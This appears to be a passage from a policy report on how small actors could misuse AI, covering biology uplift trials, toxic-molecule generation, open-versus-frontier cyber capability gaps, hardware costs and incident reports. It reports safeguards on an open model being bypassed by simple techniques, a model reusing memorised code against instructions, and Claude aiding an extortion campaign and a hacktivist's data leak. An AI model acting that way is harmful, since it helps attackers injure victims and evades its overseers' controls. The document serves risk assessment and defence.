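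The protection was uneven, however. A single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss in the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. Further training on the missing proteins also undid the protection. The table shows how much computation a filtered model needed to predict one group of viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The dollar figures use the researchers' price of $4 an hour for an H100.

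| Parameters | Original training, FLOP | Retraining, FLOP | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.3 to 0.4 × 10^18 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 | about $14 |
| 3 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 14 to 24 × 10^18 | $47 to $79 |

The cost of retraining rises faster than the size of the model. Between the first row and the last, the number of parameters grows 20-fold and the cost about 50-fold. If the same trend held, retraining a model a hundred times larger than the last one would cost roughly $26,000. This extrapolates a long way from three data points, but a small company could pay even several times that amount.

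Filtering training data therefore makes a published model less useful to someone who downloads it and uses it as is, but does little to stop someone who has the missing data and knows how to train a model. For biology models, restricting access to the most sensitive data is thus a better safeguard than restricting the model, as long as nobody has already published the data.

Thinking Machines Lab hopes that developers can eventually separate dangerous knowledge from general intelligence, and cites *Deep Ignorance* as early evidence. It presents this as a research question rather than something it achieved with Inkling. A capable model might work out what its developers had removed, and much dangerous knowledge is hard to tell from ordinary science. In the meantime, the company proposes releasing models in stages. Customers could first fine-tune a model on the developer's machines, where the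 developer can monitor them and close their accounts. The developer would publish the parameters only if the evidence supported doing so. Small firms would get most of what they want from an open model, though they would have to rent it from the developer.

### Novices at a computer

If a model answers every question an attacker asks, the danger depends on whether the answers let the attacker do something they could not do before. Researchers call this gain in ability "uplift" and measure it against what people can do with the resources they already have, usually the internet.

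Early trials asked people only for written plans or answers. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave such tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

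More recent models made a much larger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions, alternating between problems with AI help and those with the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, each either with AI or without it. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025.

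AI help raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of an answer being right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. With the rounded percentages, the ratio is:

(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

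Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large gain, but the novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert results. The conditions were unequal, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many novices did not know when to trust them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model alone answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for novices with AI.

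Almost 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence is fairly indirect, because it comes from software that searched participants' written comments for complaints, and some of the questions were ordinary biology that a model has little reason to refuse. The sample was also small, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

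### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

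The participants received a goal but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI finished them (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The comparison is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

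The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial would have had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success with AI, and a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The trial therefore ruled out AI turning novices into virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

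Other measurements suggest that AI did help. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85 per cent. This is the best available estimate for bench work, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

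The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, was one of the trial's two named funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. To guard against wishful analysis, the researchers registered their plan before they learned who had been in which group.

The trial used no model newer than August 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The results are therefore no reassurance about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

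### Why paper and bench disagree

AI more than tripled novices' accuracy in one study but barely changed their success rate in the other. The two studies used largely the same models, so the difference in results must come from the tasks or the participants.

Part of the explanation is that a lack of information was not always what held the novices back. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one of their eight collections, a long virology design problem on which the AI group scored 53 per cent and the group without AI scored 58. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the method. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this result is only suggestive. In the laboratory, too, people without AI could look up published procedures and watch somebody carry them out.

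How much AI help with planning raises overall success depends on how many novices can already find a workable plan and how many can carry one out. Suppose a project requires both steps, and half of all novices could carry out a good plan. If AI raises the share who find one from 5 to 17 per cent, overall success rises from 2.5 to 8.5 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent can already find a plan online, that AI raises this to 95 per cent, and that only 8 per cent have the practical skill to carry it out. Overall success then rises only from 6.4 to 7.6 per cent. In groups of 77, that would be about five successes without AI and six with it, too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

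Laboratory skill is largely tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and demonstration and find it hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. More than half of the participants managed cell culture without AI, although experts had expected novices to find it hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. Most failed at DNA assembly, which looks more like paperwork. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies for that task, and novices could not recognize the errors.

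Test questions also overstate how useful a model is to beginners, because experts write them in precise language and include the relevant facts. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

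Two of these obstacles are likely to shrink, because newer models make fewer mistakes about sequences and people are getting more practice with AI. The lack of tacit skill is harder to overcome, though a model with a camera view of the work could correct some errors as they happen. Someone with laboratory training can judge the advice and ask better questions, so AI may help a trained person with bad intentions more than any trial of novices can measure.

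### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly a small company could turn a useful chemistry tool into a dangerous one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in North Carolina, uses AI to invent molecules that might become drugs. Its software normally avoids molecules that it predicts to be toxic, but for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's scientists had it look for them instead. In less than six hours, on a server the company already owned, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold.

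Some of the molecules were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data, which suggests that the predictions had some basis. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions, which are generally less reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data.

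The experiment is hard to dismiss as evidence about scale. A few people with public data and one server could run it, using far less computation than any legal threshold. The building assumption fails for the design of toxic molecules, as it does for face search.

To turn a design into a weapon, somebody would still have to obtain the ingredients, some of which are legally controlled, make the substance in quantity without poisoning themselves, keep it stable and spread it among people. The software did none of this. There was already no shortage of deadly designs, since industrial chemists looking for insecticides had discovered effective nerve agents before the Second World War. A list of new designs could help an attacker get past controls written for the old ones, which is a real danger, but the attacker would still have to produce the substance and spread it.

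### Aum Shinrikyo

One non-state group, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried the whole project with resources that few small actors could match. In the early 1990s it had some 10,000 followers in Japan, and estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Its members included university-trained scientists, it owned land and laboratories, and the police left it alone for years.

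The cult's biological programme failed. From 1990 it tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but none of these attempts is known to have harmed anybody. In one case it sprayed a vaccine strain of anthrax, which is harmless to people. Its chemists did better with sarin, a nerve agent that German scientists had discovered in 1938. Attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 22 people, counting two who died of their injuries years later, and injured thousands. The cult had planned far larger attacks and had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. It made the batch for the Tokyo attack in a hurry, and the sarin was impure.

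Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a Center for a New American Security study. They attribute much of the failure of the cult's biological agents to missing tacit knowledge, and some to the way the cult worked. It chose people for loyalty as well as skill, kept its projects secret even from other members, and continued projects with poor results because the leader wanted them. The cult could pay for equipment and time, but it had no one who could explain why the agents had no effect.

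The case supports the use assumption, with one serious reservation. Aum had money, buildings and staff, but lacked knowledge and good advice. A capable AI model can supply advice, so the cult's failure is good evidence that resources alone are not enough, but much weaker evidence that a group with both resources and a patient expert adviser would fail. Aum's scientists were also not complete novices, and we cannot tell from the laboratory trial how much better people like them would do. However, a group that ignored unwelcome results from its own scientists might also have ignored them from a machine.

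### Rare people and forbidden experiments

No ethical experiment can test a real attack. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in reality by using a harmless virus, providing a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, buy the supplies without attracting attention, join the steps together and then use the result. But a determined attacker would also have advantages over the trial's participants, who had only eight weeks, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had no strong reason to succeed. Nobody knows whether these differences made the trial easier or harder overall than a real attack.

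Experiments also measure typical people, while a catastrophe needs only one exceptional person. Suppose AI would enable one novice in a thousand to do something terrible. The chance that a group of 77 includes at least one such person is:

1 − 0.999^77 ≈ 7 per cent

Such a trial would therefore miss the danger about 93% of the time, yet a million users would include a thousand such people. No laboratory trial can show how many of them would want to hurt anyone.

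## Measurements: how far open models trail the leading ones, and what they cost to run

Anyone who would misuse a capable model first has to get one, and researchers can measure how long that takes. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, the closed model's developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts or withdraw the model.

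### How to measure a gap

The simplest method is to pick a score and compare the dates when a leading model and an open model reached it. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, whose score DeepSeek R1 matched 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether this was the gap in September or in January. The gap can be measured only once the open model has caught up, but governments planning their defences need to know its length before then, when they can only guess.

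Luck also affects the dates. The first model to pass a given score has often scored slightly above its real ability. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a score early by luck, which exaggerates the gap.

Combining many tests reduces the effect of luck. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together:

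p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better would solve it 91 per cent of the time. The method can compare models given different tests, but it treats ability in a field as a single quantity.

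The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with three closed American models. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
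| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the maximum on the science questions, so there is hardly any gap between them. The differences are much larger on PortBench, which CAISI has never published, so no developer could have trained a model on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

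Prompts change the results too. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, counting a success in either the standard version of the test or a "nudged" one, which gives the model two chances at each flaw.

The number of tokens a model may use can affect its performance more than the gap between open and leading models does. In a study described by The Decoder, Lyptus Research rated models by how long the hardest cyber tasks they could manage would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that this measure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equalled about ten months of progress, more than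 the 5.7 months by which open models trailed.

### The British study

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

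The shorter estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the hardest work.

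The longer estimate comes mainly from a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack route. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

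UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model that stalls may also either lack the skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. These conditions helped all the models, so they matter more for judging real danger than for judging the gap. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their scores probably understate their abilities slightly.

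The claim that the gap has narrowed is less certain than the current estimate. It is based on comparing two open models with internal tests from 2025 that UK AISI has not published in detail. Both open models also matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances.

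### Other estimates

Like the British, CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI, which uses its own general index, found in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average. In May 2026 it put the gap since January at four months, or 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the institute's Barry, bases its estimate for cyber ability alone on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

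| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
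| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models | 5.7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

All the estimates of the gap fall between three and seven months, which is close agreement given how different the tests are. But CAISI found a wider gap in general ability than in cyber, while Epoch AI found the opposite. UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing and Epoch AI found that it was widening slightly, though in different fields. Claims that open models are catching up or falling behind by a month or two are therefore unreliable.

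The gap for a single model can vary greatly depending on the measure. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company published the model's parameters. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one run out of ten. According to UK AISI, the first model to do so was Mythos Preview in April, in three runs out of ten. Measured by the first complete attack, the gap was therefore three months. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20, so on that measure it had not yet reached the April level.

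One success in ten runs is weak evidence of a model's success rate. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per run has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a model with a 20 per cent chance per run has an 89 per cent chance.

### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the model's parameters for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners had access in the meantime. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release.

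Z.ai's own figures show that the gap between open and leading models depends on the skill tested. Its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it also beat the stronger Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but trailed it on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

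After GLM-5.3 was released, Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a system, in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent), and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the difference would be too small to show which model is better. GLM-5.3 trailed by four to five months on this ability, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement in April.

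Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This matters less for an open-weight model, since anyone with the parameters and the skill to alter them can remove the refusals altogether. But it means that people without that skill could misuse the model too.

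Anthropic competes with the developers of downloadable models. It sells closed models at higher prices, has drafted federal legislation on AI, and benefits if customers or lawmakers come to distrust those rivals. It also chose the tests. But Anthropic found that a free model nearly equals the one it had considered too dangerous for general release. That finding does little to promote its products, and others have found much the same.

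CAISI published its own assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that CAISI's tests supported Anthropic's findings. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

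Irregular, a security research company, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Z.ai released the parameters of GLM-5.3 more than eight months later, so this comparison suggests a longer gap than Anthropic's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

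Irregular also found a problem that affects many such tests. Its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model reproduced some of the code from memory. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is impossible for an unknown flaw in real software because no clean version exists. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also used memorised code, so the problem casts more doubt on scores for discovering flaws than on the difference between open and closed models.

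### The leaders keep moving

The frontier has moved past the level Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it without help. The network is hardened and has no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

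The result has limits because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. But the change since April is still large. Only one model could then complete The Last Ones, which was small, weakly defended and designed to be solvable.

The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the gap in months stays constant. If the length of task a closed model can handle doubles every 5.7 months and open models stay 5.7 months behind, open models will always be able to handle tasks half as long. The difference is 5 hours when closed models can handle 10-hour tasks, and 50 hours when they can handle 100-hour tasks. This performance effect helps defenders who use the leading models, but a company gains nothing from the lead if it has not fixed a flaw by the time open models can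 exploit it.

GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026. If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Zero Energy, an open model able to beat it could be available between January and April 2027. This projection rests on a few earlier cases, and open models may take longer to match a jump of this size. They did not take long the previous time, though. Kimi K3 could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench in July, and within weeks GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

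### What it costs to run them

Open models are generally cheaper to use. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as its American rivals.

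On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These comparisons favour the cheaper models because they exclude every task that either model sometimes failed. UK AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so its real expenses may have differed.

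Low prices can make up for some lack of ability. The $85 that buys 100 million tokens from Opus buys 185 million from GLM-5.2 or about 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra tokens allow more attempts, which is a great advantage on a task the cheap model solves one time in twenty, provided the user can recognise a success. They do not help if the model cannot do the task at all or if failed attempts would attract attention.

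*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives an average cost per task of $0.68 for GLM-5.3 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic found that Flash, the lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That is the cost of one success, so it doesn't show what an attacker would spend on average, but it is far less than a browser security expert would charge for an hour.

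All these prices are for models run on somebody else's machines. Anyone who wants to hide their requests from a provider has to run the model privately, which is harder with the strongest models. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which has 700 billion parameters according to eWeek and 750 billion according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion, which may refer to a different version. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips newer than the H100 and stored each parameter in one byte, which seems to be how Z.ai serves the model.

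At one byte each, 700 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes. Nine H100s could just hold them, and sixteen would leave ample room for the model's working memory. Sixteen would cost $32 an hour to rent at the price assumed earlier, or about $400,000 to buy at an assumed $25,000 each. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would shrink it to 350 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The compressed model would still take up nearly fifteen times the memory of the 24-gigabyte gaming card that can adapt an image generator.

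Most people with only a home computer cannot run a private copy of the strongest open model, but a small company or a criminal group with some income could. An individual can rent the chips for an evening. The cloud company would then know who paid and how long the job took, but would not normally see what the model wrote.

### Puri's small models

Models that need much less hardware are also becoming more capable. Puri, the RAND researcher who simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns, collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Among the models above a given average, he recorded the size below which the smallest quarter fell. For models averaging above 35 per cent, that size shrank about tenfold in a year.

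The direction of the trend is not in doubt, but the figure of ten is less certain for several reasons. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 per cent, so 35 was a modest score even then. Puri concedes that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. His measure can also fall without any technical progress. Hobbyists adapt small models far more often than large ones because it is cheaper, and if they upload hundreds of variants of one good small model, those variants fill up the smallest quarter. Because a small model can take as much computation to train as a large one, the trend is a much better guide to what people can run than to what they can build.

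Prices for closed models have fallen similarly. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth as much for GPT-4.1, which performs as well on many tests.

He based his simulations on real campaigns, including the automated posting around the Brexit referendum, which he puts at 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He varied the uncertain quantities, such as the size of the model and the length of each post, and recorded the range of computing power needed. A single V100 or the graphics processor of a high-end Apple computer was enough for most of that range, and ten V100s were enough for all of it. The United States does not restrict the export of either processor.

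A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each, and its operator uses a model with 30 billion parameters, the upper limit in the study. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, the total is:

2 × (3 × 10^10) × (100,000 × 50) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP

A V100 running at 40 per cent of its peak could do that arithmetic in under two hours. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 60 gigabytes, which would require two of the larger V100s, and producing the text would take longer than that estimate. Even if it took fifty times as long, the operator would finish within a week.

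The weaker assumption is that producing as many posts as a campaign did would have the same effect. Puri says that the Brexit posts are thought to have influenced the result, but a count of posts cannot show that they did. His simulations also leave out accounts, stolen contact lists and everything else a campaign needs besides content.

The same ten chips would not run GLM-5.3. Ten of the larger V100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, less than the model needs even at half a byte per parameter. Puri's result therefore applies to fraud, fabricated images and propaganda, but not to the network attacks that UK AISI and Irregular tested. If models keep shrinking as fast as he measured, the same chips may soon run models capable of those attacks.

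His finding that every ordinary job needed more computing power than any harmful campaign also depends on the jobs he picked. One biomedical experiment used enough computing power to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts or pictures, but a small office that transcribes ten calls a day would need much less. Even so, a few common examples are enough to show that rationing computing power would restrict laboratories and ordinary businesses first.

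### Who did the building

Nearly all the small actors in these measurements use models rather than build them. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, was founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025, double its 2024 revenue, and that its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Z.ai is much smaller than OpenAI, and its 2025 revenue is below the $500 million at which California's law requires a developer to publish a risk framework, but it is not a small group in the ordinary sense. The building assumption has therefore held so far for models like GLM-5.3, but the copying assumption failed on the day Z.ai published the model's parameters.

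The way Z.ai improved the model is a bigger problem for the building assumption. According to the company, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Z.ai deliberately included cyber tasks in the training. GLM-5.2 was already available for download, so another group could in principle have done the same without paying for pre-training.

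It is doubtful that a small group could improve a model much through extra training. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss on hacking puzzles barely improved its score. Z.ai got far more from its extra training, presumably because it started from a stronger model and had more and better exercises. Someone has to build those exercises, check the answers automatically and run the model through them many times. Z.ai has not said what this cost, so outsiders can't tell whether it would take five people or two hundred.

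Distillation is much cheaper. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 difficult questions, with step-by-step answers from one of Google's Gemini models, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The training, together with a simple way of making the model produce longer reasoning, raised its score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 8 to 17.

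Alibaba's original training of 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the earlier formula. That is 2.4 million hours on one H100, or nearly $5 million, and about 350,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. A handful of researchers improved the model, but Alibaba supplied the general ability and Google supplied the reasoning. The $14 for fine-tuning does not include the skilled work of choosing the questions or the experiments that failed.

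The result also comes from one small test in mathematics, where answers are short and easy to check. A thousand written examples would probably teach a model much less about attacking a network, which involves hundreds of actions that depend on how the target responds. Distillation lets small teams reproduce part of what the leading models can do, soon after those models appear, as long as the teams can get their outputs. If the large companies stopped publishing models and blocked bulk collection of answers, small teams would keep what they had already copied but would find it hard to go much further.

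The supply of open models shows little sign of stopping, because so many ordinary firms now depend on it. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to adapt (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool.

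The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop its own open models. These measures could make American companies less dependent on China, but anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it, and a successful American programme would give small actors another strong model to download.

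## Incident reports: what small groups have done with AI

Incident reports add to capability tests by describing what people have done with a model. The most detailed public reports come from Anthropic, which looks for misuse of its Claude models, bans the accounts it catches and publishes some of the cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the stronger Fable or Mythos.

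### Five cases

An earlier edition, from August 2025, described an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* lists healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims. CyberInsider attributes the campaign to one actor. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped the attacker move through the victims' networks. It then analysed the stolen data to estimate how much each victim might pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, so demands to 17 victims would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. How much the victims paid is not public.

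In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. With Claude's help the hacktivist also built and anonymously published a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks. Anyone could then look up people connected with a particular political movement by name, and the harm from that exposure has no obvious dollar value.

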